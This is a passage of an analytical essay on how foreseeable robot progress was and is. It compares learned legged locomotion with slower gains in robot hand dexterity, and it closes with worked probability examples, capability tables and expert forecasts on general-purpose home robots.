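Robot hands are a harder case, because they also showed the stronger sign, a transfer to hardware. In 2018, the year of Minitaur's gallop, researchers at OpenAI trained a robot hand in a heavily randomized simulation to turn a block in its fingers. Tan and colleagues described grasping as a task where learning already worked, and walking as harder to learn on real machines. An observer in 2018 could reasonably have expected hands to advance first, as the survey respondents did. Yet by the summer of 2026 no robot had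 publicly folded laundry as fast as a shop worker.

Self-driving cars showed different signs of progress, such as striking demonstrations, falling costs and heavy investment, but the delay was similar. Cars could steer themselves within a lane long before any company let one carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and driverless taxis still operate only in selected areas. Part of the reason is that a driverless taxi service can tolerate much less failure than a race can. Lightning fell during a 21-kilometre race and still beat the human record, whereas a car that crashed every 21 kilometres would be useless.

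A rule with false alarms can still be worth having. Suppose an observer gives some new robot ability a 10 percent chance of arriving within five years. Suppose also that the sign appears before 90 percent of the abilities that do arrive in that time and 20 percent of those that don't. After seeing the sign, the observer should raise the chance to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 ≈ 33 percent

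That is more than three times the starting figure, but an observer who predicted the change would still be wrong two times in three. The inputs are invented, but a success in simulation could have justified at most about this much confidence.

Under a stricter rule, an observer would wait until policies trained wholly in simulation had worked on robots in two laboratories, then ask whether the successful behaviour was easy to simulate. Walking passes both tests in early 2019, because the simulator needs to model only one robot and the ground. Laundry fails the second test because cloth folds in countless ways, and driving in traffic fails it because the simulator must also model other people. An observer in 2019 could have applied the second test, because Jakobi had raised the question of what is easy to simulate in 1998.

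But the stricter rule could still have produced a wrong forecast. Someone applying it in 2019 could have argued that mud, snow and thick vegetation are as hard to simulate as cloth, and concluded that robots would stay on hard floors. A year later ANYmal crossed all three after training only on rigid ground. The rule fits the history of walking partly because its author already knew the result and could choose which difficulties to count.

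### What jumps in other technologies suggest

Anyone who followed the right quantity could have seen some past jumps coming. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes one from AI Impacts' collection. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when the first non-stop flight took about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete for this record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. Once their range reached that distance, the record jumped to reflect all their earlier gains in speed.

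The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. An unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of knots to get that far, so the first one to cross an ocean had to be far faster than aircraft. Grace argues that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump.

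Simulated walkers resemble the early aeroplanes. They improved for years without affecting what any physical robot could do, because that required a simulator good enough for a policy trained in it to work on a real robot. Once Tan's and Hwangbo's teams had passed that threshold, techniques that others had developed in simulation, including varied terrain and staged difficulty, could quickly be used on robots. But aeroplane range is measured in miles, so in 1910 anyone could plot how far aeroplanes were from crossing an ocean. Nobody had a scale for how close a simulator was to being good enough, so an observer could expect a burst of progress after the threshold without knowing when a team would pass it.

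Jumps also tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters should respond to a surprising result by expecting more of them. Survey respondents in 2022 did the opposite when they moved their forecast for the 5-kilometre race to a later date.

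Base rates alone would not have led an observer to expect a sudden change in robot walking; that required evidence about robots. The essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* uses a Wikipedia list of 50 technologies that were not chosen for having sudden jumps, which avoids a bias in AI Impacts' collection. Its author judged that 12 of them had a big discontinuity and guessed that about four would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. From these figures, the author estimated that a technology picked at random has roughly a 0.1 percent chance of a discontinuity each year, or about 1 percent in a decade.

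A commenter on the essay argues that researchers with enough archives and hindsight can make almost any development look continuous, and that it helps nobody else if a "tiny niche of researchers" once watched a number rise without knowing what it meant. The commenter would rather ask whether a change was sudden for the large groups who had to react to it. The author replied that the objection did not apply to the 50 cases, since radar, for example, had improved step by step during the Second World War and still counted as a jump. The objection is a good one for walking, though, because the relevant work from 1998 to 2019 was spread across evolutionary robotics, computer animation and machine learning. A robot company that followed only its own field would have missed most of it.

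### Who was paying attention?

Jonathan Hurst said that perhaps six people understood the significance of Cassie's 2021 run, which suggests that even people inside robotics missed the change. The number is obviously a figure of speech, and Hurst helped create Cassie, so he has some motive to think the world undervalued it.

Hurst told Scientific American that the reaction of those few people was "I didn't realize reinforcement learning could actually control a robot". These roboticists had not seen the change coming, even after Minitaur, two years of ANYmal results and Cassie's own climb up a flight of stairs. Some of them may have accepted the evidence for four legs but doubted that it would carry over to two, which was reasonable in 2019 but less so by the summer of 2021.

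The change was foreseeable in the sense that the papers were public and free to read. But to foresee it, an observer had to believe results from simulation before there was much reward for doing so, and ignore many similar-looking papers that came to nothing.

### How foreseeable was it?

The table gives rough chances that an observer could have defended for each of two outcomes happening within ten years of the date in the first column. These are judgements made with knowledge of what happened, so they are probably more accurate than a real observer's would have been.

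| Date | A robot crosses rough outdoor ground with a controller trained in simulation | A two-legged robot beats the human half-marathon record |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 5% (did not happen) | 1% (did not happen) |
| 2010 | 20% (happened, in 2020) | 3% (did not happen) |
| Mid-2015 | 60% (happened) | 15% (missed by ten months) |
| Early 2019 | 90% (happened) | 35% (happened) |

The direction of the change was the easiest part to foresee. From mid-2015, the evidence suggested that robots would walk much better, whether engineers wrote the controllers or trained them, and the falls in Pomona were a poor reason to doubt this.

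An observer could have foreseen the general method long before it was clear that it would succeed. Jakobi had described randomized simulation by 1998, and Wang's team had applied it to walking by 2010, but an observer could not have told from those papers which of many promising ideas would work best. By early 2019 it was fairly clear that randomized simulation would.

The dates were the hardest part to predict. An observer in 2019 who noticed the three-year gap could have predicted when robots would walk on rough ground to within about a year, though from only a couple of earlier gaps. Reading about controllers would not have been enough to predict when the running records would be set, because that also depended on when companies would decide to spend money on racing robots.

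## Why has skilled use of the hands improved more slowly than walking?

Robot hands and legs both began benefiting from training in simulation in 2018, but legs have since improved much faster. A hand has to be much more precise than a foot, and a simulator for hands has to reproduce the objects as well as the robot. Most recent progress in manipulation (using arms and hands on objects) has come from robots that copy people.

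### Two centimetres and two millimetres

Suppose a robot with its centre of mass a metre up puts a foot down 2 centimetres from the planned spot. The foot is much longer than that, so the ankle motor can often press through another part of the sole and put the centre of pressure where the plan wanted it. If the controller doesn't react at all, the capture point, where the robot could come to rest, moves away from the plan by

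2 cm × (e^(ωt) − 1)

after t seconds, where ω is 3.1 per second. By the end of a 0.4-second step that is about 5 centimetres, and the robot can make up for it by placing the next foot 5 centimetres further over. It doesn't need to know what went wrong, because the error shows up in the motion of its body.

If a robot arm holds a USB-C plug 2 millimetres too high, the plug hits the casing, because the plug is about 2.4 millimetres thick and the socket leaves it roughly a tenth of a millimetre to spare. The arm pushes toward its target position like a spring. If the target is 6 millimetres inside the socket and the arm's stiffness is 5 newtons per millimetre, the arm ends up pushing on the casing with 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3-kilogram object. Repeating the same attempt will fail too. The robot has to detect that the plug has stopped, work out which way it is misaligned, and search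 for the opening without bending anything.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, similarly notes that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Many current systems also cannot achieve 2-millimetre accuracy. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson guessed from videos that robots trained on human demonstrations were accurate to about 1 to 3 centimetres.

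Robots can insert plugs if they work slowly or specialize in that task. Rivière and Denain cite a system that inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL claims 99 percent reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs.

### Objects that move when touched

A walking robot mostly deals with one object, the ground. Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything." A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each behave differently when a hand picks them up. In ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, Ryan Julian, who worked on robot learning at DeepMind, gives the example of doorknobs, which come in countless designs that a home robot has to be able to work.

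Even a simple grip shows why this variety matters. To hold an object between two fingers, each finger must press with at least

weight / (2 × friction coefficient)

A careful walking policy can work on a whole range of floors, but a single grip force may not work for two different objects. Holding a 300-gram wet glass between two fingers takes 7.4 newtons from each finger if the coefficient of friction is 0.2. Holding a paper cup with 200 grams of coffee takes only 1.6 newtons from each if the coefficient is 0.6. If the cup crumples at 5 newtons, no single force suits both, and a compromise of 6 newtons would drop the glass and crush the cup.

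The robot therefore has to find out quickly what it is holding. A walking robot can learn about the ground over several steps, because it can usually recover from a bad one. But Julian points out that a cup knocked off a table may be permanently out of the robot's reach.

Success is also harder to define for many hand tasks. A robot can learn much of walking from a reward for forward speed and a few penalties. The reward for turning a block can be the change in the angle between the block and its target, which a simulator can compute exactly. The reward for folding a shirt has to reflect whether the sleeves lie flat and the edges meet. Few simulators model cloth well, and a physical robot has to be scored from camera images.

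### Dactyl

OpenAI's Dactyl project, described in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), tested the walking recipe on a task with a reward that was easy to define. It used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a tendon-driven robot hand with five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to one target orientation after another until it dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets in a row. The policy earned points for reducing the angle to the target, earned 5 more for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the block.

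The team varied the block's size by 5 percent either way, friction by 30 percent and masses by 50 percent. It also varied the joints' damping and the direction of gravity, delayed some commands, and pushed the block at random. It occasionally froze the simulated tracking markers, because real ones sometimes lose their signal. A network with memory let the policy adapt during a trial.

The simulations ran on 384 machines with a total of 6,144 processor cores and produced about two years of practice every hour. The simulated hand learned the task in about 3 years of practice (1.5 hours of computing) without randomization, but needed about 100 years (50 hours) to reach the same performance with it. Those 100 years are more than 250 times the practice that Kumar and colleagues later used to train their A1 robot to walk.

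| Training | Median targets in a row on the real hand |
|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 |
| Without sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Without varied physics | 2 |
| Without the extra delays, pushes and other unmodelled effects | 2 |
| No randomization | 0 |

Randomization clearly worked, as it did for legs, but the real hand still did worse than the simulated one, whose median trial reached the maximum of 50 successful turns. In ten real trials with all randomizations, the hand made 188 successful turns and failed nine times, or about one failure for every 21 turns. Its median was only 5 with an eight-sided prism, and it could hardly turn a ball. The researchers suspected that this was because they had not varied how objects roll, or because a ball is more sensitive to details the simulator left out, such as screw holes in the hand. The block also sometimes caught in one of these holes.

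The hand had touch sensors, but the policy didn't use them because the team could not simulate their readings. Each fingertip sensor measured the pressure of fluid in a small balloon, which also changed with temperature, air pressure and the shape of the contact. Walking robots use fewer signals that are this hard to model, since joint angles and body tilt provide much of the information they need.

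A year later, the same group had the hand turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program chose the moves, and the hand carried them out. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes training that began in a single simulated world and automatically widened the range of variation as the policy improved. Over several months the policy accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. In ten trials on a scramble that needs 43 moves, counting both turns of a face and flips of the whole cube, the hand got at least halfway six times and finished twice. The cube in those trials had sensors inside it that measured the angles of its faces. When cameras had to supply those angles too, the hand got halfway twice and never finished.

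The team had modified the hand and its surroundings since 2018, and when they reran that year's block-turning policy, its median fell from 13 to 2. ANYmal's 2019 policies, by contrast, had kept working after changes to the robot's weight and joints. Automatic randomization helped, and the best new policy reached a median of 42 on the block. But contact between fingers and an object seems to leave much less room for hardware changes than contact between feet and a floor.

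OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, and the news came out the following July. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba blamed a shortage of data and said training a model on large existing collections gave "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'" than letting a robot generate its own experience. He also said he still believed in the approach and that a company devoted to robotics would probably have continued. The closure is therefore more evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of a limit to the method.

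OpenAI has since returned to robotics with a different plan. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) reports that OpenAI's laboratory, opened in February 2025, has about 100 people collecting data and is training a robot arm on household tasks. Huxiu's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) reports that the company listed 27 robotics jobs by 19 September 2026, up from 11 in May, some of them for running large sites where real robots record data around the clock.

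### Learning from people

Those sites would supply training data for a robot foundation model, a large neural network trained first on broad data and then tuned to particular tasks. Many of the leading ones are vision-language-action models, a type that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. These models take camera images and an instruction in words, and produce robot movements.

Training usually starts from a model that already handles images and text. Developers then train it on recordings of robots doing many different tasks, and some add videos of people. To teach a new task, a person steers the robot through it hundreds of times, often by moving a second arm that the robot copies, and the model learns to reproduce the movements. In the simplest version it reduces

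(person's movement − model's movement)²

This resembles the training of ANYmal's student policy, with a person in place of the simulated teacher. Unlike that teacher, recordings cover only the situations the person went through, so a robot that drifts into a new situation may have nothing to copy.

Imitation avoids two of the difficulties with hands, because nobody has to write a reward or simulate a shirt. But people have to spend time recording demonstrations. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco startup, used 176 successful demonstrations, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. If OpenAI's 100 collectors each recorded for 2,000 hours a year, they would gather about 23 years of experience annually, an amount Dactyl's computers produced in half a day.

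Pretraining is meant to reduce the data a robot needs to learn each new task. Julian describes the hope that a business could prepare a robot with a week to a month of recordings. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest hand tasks now starts from a pretrained model. In the best test they cite, the Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models trained for single tasks, across 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks.

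General-purpose chatbots can now control robot arms too, to a limited extent. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no special robot training, steered an arm costing about $150. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Both tasks involve picking something up and putting it down, and they differ mainly in the precision needed over the last few millimetres. Anthropic found that language models did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model than when they controlled the arm directly, although the pair still did worse overall than the vision-language-action model alone.

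### What robot hands can do in 2026

Rivière and Denain graded tasks in February 2026 on the best public evidence for any robot, whatever its shape.

| Task | Stage | Success rate | Speed against a person | Shown with new objects or places? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | in commercial use | over 99% | close to human | many objects, fixed setting |
| Sorting packages | works in the lab | about 95% | 4 times slower | no |
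| Folding basic laundry | works in the lab | 75–95% on clothes, 99% on napkins | 1.7 to over 10 times slower | yes, in part |
| Tidying a bedroom | works in the lab | often fails at first try | slow | yes |
| Inserting small objects | serious limits in the lab | 83% for threading laces | 3 to 5 times slower | no |
| Cooking simple meals | only fragments | unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | no |
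| Assembling IKEA furniture | only fragments | – | – | no |

They see the last column as the main obstacle to wider use of robots, and advise readers to assume a robot can't handle new objects unless someone has shown that it can. Warehouses avoid this problem because their owners can arrange the building to suit the robot. Speed matters less, since a robot can work twenty hours a day or fold the washing while its owner is out.

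Robots have progressed further with laundry than with most household tasks. Physical Intelligence reports 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent on harder items such as jeans, and its robots have folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. They need shirts to be already buttoned, and they take about twenty times as long as a person to handle an inside-out T-shirt. DYNA Robotics has stronger evidence of reliability, but on simpler items. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with 99.4 percent success. The company gives the robot's speed as about 60 percent of a person's, but the robot averaged about 100 seconds per napkin, which would mean that a person needs a full minute. Its robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99 percent of the towels passed a quality check.

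None of this meets the 2016 survey's standard for laundry, but there are reasons why robots handled cloth before furniture. In a blog post that Brooks quotes, Holson pointed out that folding needs little force at the wrist, that a hand can do it by only opening and closing, and that a camera can see whether the grip is good. Like walking, folding tolerates small errors, in this case of a centimetre or two. Learning from demonstrations also removed the need to simulate the cloth.

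Robots are improving more slowly at tasks without that tolerance. In September 2025 Holson published fifteen challenges that an eight-year-old could mostly do, such as opening doors, using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. Physical Intelligence completed ten of them within three and a half months. Its robots succeeded in only 52 percent of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks, according to Understanding AI.

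Companies say their newer systems need less teaching. In August 2026 the startup Generalist announced a model that it said could do a new task after a single human demonstration, and Skild AI soon claimed the same after one video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. Robots at work today are much more limited. A Galbot robot that Understanding AI's reporter watched in a Chinese pharmacy warehouse in May took about 40 seconds to move each box, though Galbot says its newer robots take half as long.

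### Does dexterity need touch?

In his autumn 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks gives the fullest argument that this approach will fail. He compares robot hands with three earlier successes of learning from large collections of data: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, engineers had first worked out how to turn the raw signal into a useful form. Speech systems, for example, relied on decades of telephone research into which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it or play it back. If touch is essential to skilled hands, more video won't provide the data robots need.

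Brooks's evidence that touch is essential comes mostly from people. In an experiment at Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled, dropped matches and needed about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors sensitive to light pressure, some 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. A robot's learned policy turns current sensor readings directly into movement, while people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He thinks humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from profitable use. His company builds wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

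Holson had shared some of these doubts, and he chose several of his challenges because he thought they needed a sense of force. He partly changed his mind when he learned that Physical Intelligence's robots, which have no force sensors, had learned to use a key and spread peanut butter from camera images alone. He said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible that way.

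Russ Tedrake of MIT, whose group trains robots on large sets of demonstrations, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person controls it remotely. This is a good reply to Brooks, because the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. But the operator also draws on a lifetime of handling things, and usually works slowly.

The match experiment fits both views. The woman lit the match, so fingertip touch was not strictly necessary, though she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles. She lost speed and reliability, which is also where robots without touch do worst. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, explained the connection to Quanta by comparing manipulation to moving a chair with a car. A driver who creeps forward can control where the chair goes by position alone, but at speed the forces matter.

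Several people building these systems now hold a middle position. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, said her team had been surprised how far robots could get by learning positions alone. But she thought even an internet-sized collection of position data would very likely not be enough, since a person opening a bottle also feels it resist. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, said no useful autonomous humanoid would rely on position control alone. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, goes further and thinks vision-language-action models have the wrong structure.

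Low-gear motors like those in legs may easily provide some force information, but they are harder to fit into a hand. Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article that says hands built to human proportions end up fragile, expensive or both. Agrawal's group has tried to collect the missing touch data with a device that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove, so the robot's fingers copy the person's and record what they touch.

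Simulation is another way to get data on forces, since a simulator computes them at every contact. The computing that Dactyl needed is no longer an obstacle. *DexMimicAnything* (November 2026) trains simulated hands to copy human demonstrations, running 16,384 hands at once on a single GPU. Copying human movement removes much of the work of designing rewards. The team draws the hand's friction coefficient from 0.2 to 1.0, a much wider range than Dactyl's, and introduces random forces gradually, as researchers did for walking. It also hides tracking markers at random during training, which suggests that its policies, like Dactyl's, depend on a motion-tracking system that kitchens don't have. Agrawal is working on a related problem, teaching humanoids in simulation to yield when they push on something instead of moving rigidly between set positions.

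Building the simulations may also take less human work. Huxiu describes a researcher who gave GPT-6 Astra camera views and recorded movements from a real robot, and the model produced a working simulation of the scene, including estimates of its physical properties. If this becomes routine, it would ease the problem of variety, though every new object would still need its own model, and soft objects would still be difficult to simulate.

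Holson's second set of challenges, published in January 2026, may be a better test of Brooks's claim than the first because it includes tasks that a robot can't make easy by slowing down, such as hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. By early September, Understanding AI had found nobody who claimed to have done any task on the list.

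## What do today's robot weaknesses say about when robots will become generally capable?

Here, a generally capable robot is one that can do most of the manual work an adult can do, in places it has never seen, and reliably enough to be left unsupervised. No robot comes close to that. Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail about 88 percent of household tasks, according to Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026). Some people conclude that capable robots must be far off. Others reply that robot walking once looked hopeless too, so robots will soon learn to use their hands well.

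### Two arguments that go wrong

Anyone who took the robots' falls in Pomona as a sign that capable walking was far off would have been misled, since ANYmal crossed mud and snow only five years later. The falls showed only the limits of the controllers engineers were using at the time.

Walking is a biased example because people cite it after seeing it succeed. Self-driving cars and robot hands have both progressed more slowly than their early results suggested. Walking also had a simple reward and a fairly simple environment to simulate, and most work with the hands lacks at least one of those advantages. But cheap computing, better motors and investors' interest help with hands as well as legs, so progress in walking is still some evidence about progress with hands.

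### How much should clumsiness change a forecast?

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how little. Suppose generally capable robots are either about 5 years away ("soon") or about 20 years away ("later"), and a forecaster gives "soon" a 30 percent chance. If they are 20 years away, robots are certain to be clumsy today. If they are 5 years away, robots are very probably clumsy today as well, so put that chance at 90 percent. After seeing clumsy robots, the forecaster should believe in "soon" with a probability of

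(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1.0) = 0.27 / 0.97 ≈ 28 percent

Any number of videos of robots dropping cups would leave the forecaster about there, since both possibilities predict such videos.

Now suppose the forecaster sees a sign that is three times likelier under "soon", with a 60 percent chance of appearing under "soon" and 20 percent under "later". One candidate is a success rate in unfamiliar homes that climbs steadily as the training data grows. Starting again from 30 percent, the belief becomes

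(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56 percent

Only the ratio of the two chances matters, so 30 and 10 percent would give the same answer. Also taking the clumsiness into account lowers the result to 54 percent. If the example of walking were one and a half times as likely in a world where hands improve soon, it would raise the probability of that world from 30 to 39 percent. That ratio seems generous for an example picked after the fact.

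Clumsiness also becomes more informative with time, because robots one year from general competence should already do many things well. If robots that close to success have a 30 percent chance of being as clumsy as today's, and robots are still this clumsy four years from now, the forecaster's 30 percent probability of general competence by the following year should fall to about 11 percent.

The weakest part of this calculation is the factor of three, which a forecaster who forgets past false alarms will set too high. Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice when signs share a cause. Two independent signs that each triple the odds would raise a probability of 30 percent to 79 percent, but if a single burst of investment produced both, the second adds much less.

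### What to check instead

A more useful question is which input is still missing and how fast it is changing. The history of robot walking suggests six things to check.

- Is there a cheap source of training experience? For walking it was simulation. The quantity to follow is useful practice per dollar.
- Can a computer score an attempt? If a person has to judge every attempt, practice costs at least that person's time.
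- Does the skill work in unseen settings? For walking, the important step was from the simulator to a physical robot.
- How many falls or errors are there per hour, and how fast is that number falling? The count should include every rescue by a person. Hardly anyone published it for walking.
- Does the hardware survive learning? The useful measure is hours of work between repairs.
- How much money is going in, and how many teams are trying? For running, the money came late and largely determined when the records fell.

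When robots become generally capable depends more on the requirement that takes longest to meet than on average progress across all of them. Engineers could have written a reward for walking decades before they had a dependable way to train a network on it.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026) lists things that humanoid companies had not shown by the start of the year, such as a battery that lasts for hours, a robot that recharges itself, and physical support for an elderly person getting out of bed. Such a list is useful because items can be crossed off as robots achieve them. By October, the newest humanoid from the California company Figure could run for five hours and charge wirelessly, according to Fox (2026) in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. Physical help for elderly people is still missing. In the middle of the year, Brooks wrote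 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no robot had repeatedly managed even one such task.

### Laundry, tidying and wiring

The table applies the six checks to three tasks, using evidence from 2026.

| Check | Folding laundry at shop speed | Tidying an unfamiliar home | Wiring a house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap training experience | demonstrations, at moderate cost | films of people, growing fast | very little |
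| Score from a computer | partly, from camera images | partly, by checking where objects end up | partly, from electrical tests |
| Unseen settings | shown for some garments and rooms | 56% success in 30 new homes | not shown |
| Errors | under 1% on napkins, 25% on jeans | 44% of attempts | unknown |
| Hardware | adequate at low speed | adequate for light objects | probably too weak and imprecise |
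| Money and teams | many | many | few |

Laundry robots mainly need to get faster. The best shirt-folding robot that Rivière and Denain found, from DYNA Robotics, folds about 40 shirts an hour, or one every 90 seconds. If a shop worker takes 20 seconds, the robot has to become 4.5 times as fast, which would take a little over two years if its time per shirt halved every year. That may be optimistic, because robots that copy a slow human operator learn slow movements, and contact forces matter more as a hand speeds up. But progress is easy to measure, and commercial laundries will pay for it.

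The most interesting new evidence is on tidying. In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes around San Francisco Bay and sent in humanoids running its Helix 2.5 model to put toys away, make beds and fold towels. According to Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and an attempt counted as a failure if it was only partly successful or a person stepped in for safety. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version trained on the same task data but without Figure's new pretraining succeeded in 9 percent.

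Figure calls this "zero-shot", meaning without any training for the test. The homes and the objects were new, but the robot had practised all three chores elsewhere. This is good evidence that a robot can carry a learned chore over to a new house, but it doesn't show whether the robot can do chores it has never practised. Some competitors say the model does not generalize at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That goes too far unless Figure's comparison was faulty, since a jump from 9 to 56 percent in unfamiliar homes is a form of generalization. However, Figure chose the three chores and designed and ran the test itself.

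The pretraining data came from Index, an app where people upload films of their everyday activity. At its launch, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*, more than 44,000 people contributed each week, and each 1,000 hours of film covered 116 environments and 1,146 objects. By October, more than 90,000 weekly contributors were adding about 35 minutes of film every second. That is 2,100 seconds of experience per second, close to the 2,400 that a single GPU produced for ANYmal in 2021.

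The simulated ANYmal, however, practised with its own body, sensed every contact force, and could try something else after a failure, whereas a film of someone making a bed records no forces and shows only what that person did.

The variety of these recordings probably matters as much as the quantity. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence retrained its π0.5 model without recordings from robots in many other homes. The rate at which the robot followed instructions fell from 86 to 66 percent in familiar settings and from 94 to 33 percent in unfamiliar ones.

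Robots are still unreliable at tidying. A household that asked for five chores a day would find about two undone every day at 56 percent success, but only one every 20 days at 99 percent. It is uncertain how quickly more data can close that gap. Benjie Holson told Scientific American that each step toward generalization seems to take ten times as much data. If each tenfold increase halved the failure rate, cutting it from 44 percent to about 1.4 percent would take five halvings, and so 100,000 times the data. If the real relationship is anything like that, robots will need to learn more from each hour of data or practise on their own, as walking robots did.

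Wiring a house lacks almost everything on the list. An electrician pulls cable through holes in the frame, strips the ends, pushes them into cramped boxes and tightens the terminals. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, a much tidier job, and robots on building sites mostly handled single steps such as bricklaying or demolition. Rivière and Denain add that building sites, unlike warehouses, change constantly. The reward is better than it looks, because a cheap tester can show whether a circuit works, but a loose terminal can pass that test and start a fire years later.

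Investment could speed up the automation of wiring, because the United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers. Two signs of progress would be companies filming electricians at work and robots that can thread a cable in an unfamiliar building. Either sign alone would be weak evidence, but both together would suggest that the 2023 survey's estimate of 17 years is too long.

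The chance that robots will publicly demonstrate each task by the end of 2031 might be 80 percent for laundry at shop speed, 50 percent for tidying an unfamiliar home with 99 percent success, and 15 percent for wiring a new house without help. These percentages are rough judgements, and the order of the tasks is more reliable.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts for embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, differ partly because people are predicting different things. The boldest are about the number of robots. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing the Optimus humanoid, told Chinese state television that there would be at least a billion humanoids within ten years, as 科技狐's *通用人形机器人，未来3年没戏？* (2026) reports. 科技狐 itself thinks that a machine's shape should follow from its job, and that people expect robots to look human because of a century of fiction.

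Manufacturers shipped about 17,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. To reach Musk's figure of a billion in total by the end of 2035, shipments would have to almost triple every year for ten years. IDC's forecast for 2030 implies that they will roughly double each year. Brooks, who is skeptical of humanoids, compares them with SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38 percent a year over eight years, a rate he considers very fast for a complex technology. Morgan Stanley also expects nearly a billion humanoids, but by 2050, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

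Other optimists predicted abilities, which are easier to check. In January, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed that humanoids would reach human-level ability during 2026. With less than a month left, the best result in unfamiliar homes is a 56 percent success rate on three practised chores. Early in the year, Rintamaki argued in *The One Nine Thesis* that robots could reach human speed and 90 percent general reliability by the end of 2026, which now looks almost as unlikely.

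Rintamaki's reasons have held up better than the forecast date. Rintamaki argued that developers could increase several kinds of training data at once. For example, the robot company 1X had used only 900 hours of first-person video, an amount that could feasibly grow a hundredfold within the year. Figure's contributors now upload 900 hours in about 26 minutes. Data has therefore grown even faster than Rintamaki expected, but robots have improved much less than that growth might suggest. This is a reason to be cautious about using the growth of training data to predict how soon robots will become skilled with their hands.

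Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, said in January that none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. His reason is that methods that worked for language don't work for robots. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls the idea that more training data will solve the problem fundamentally flawed. The strongest evidence for their views is that today's robots usually fail at tasks outside their training. Early evidence against them is that Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not trained on.

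Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040. In 2018 he gave dates of 2030 and 2035 for products that can get around almost any American home. In mid-2026 he thought even those dates might be too early, because nobody had demonstrated the ability in a laboratory. Figure's test in September partly addressed this because it took place in real homes, but it did not show a robot coping with stairs, pets and people in every sort of house.

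Holson's forecast is useful because he changed it in response to evidence. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He still expects at least six years because a lot of work remains between a laboratory video and a product.

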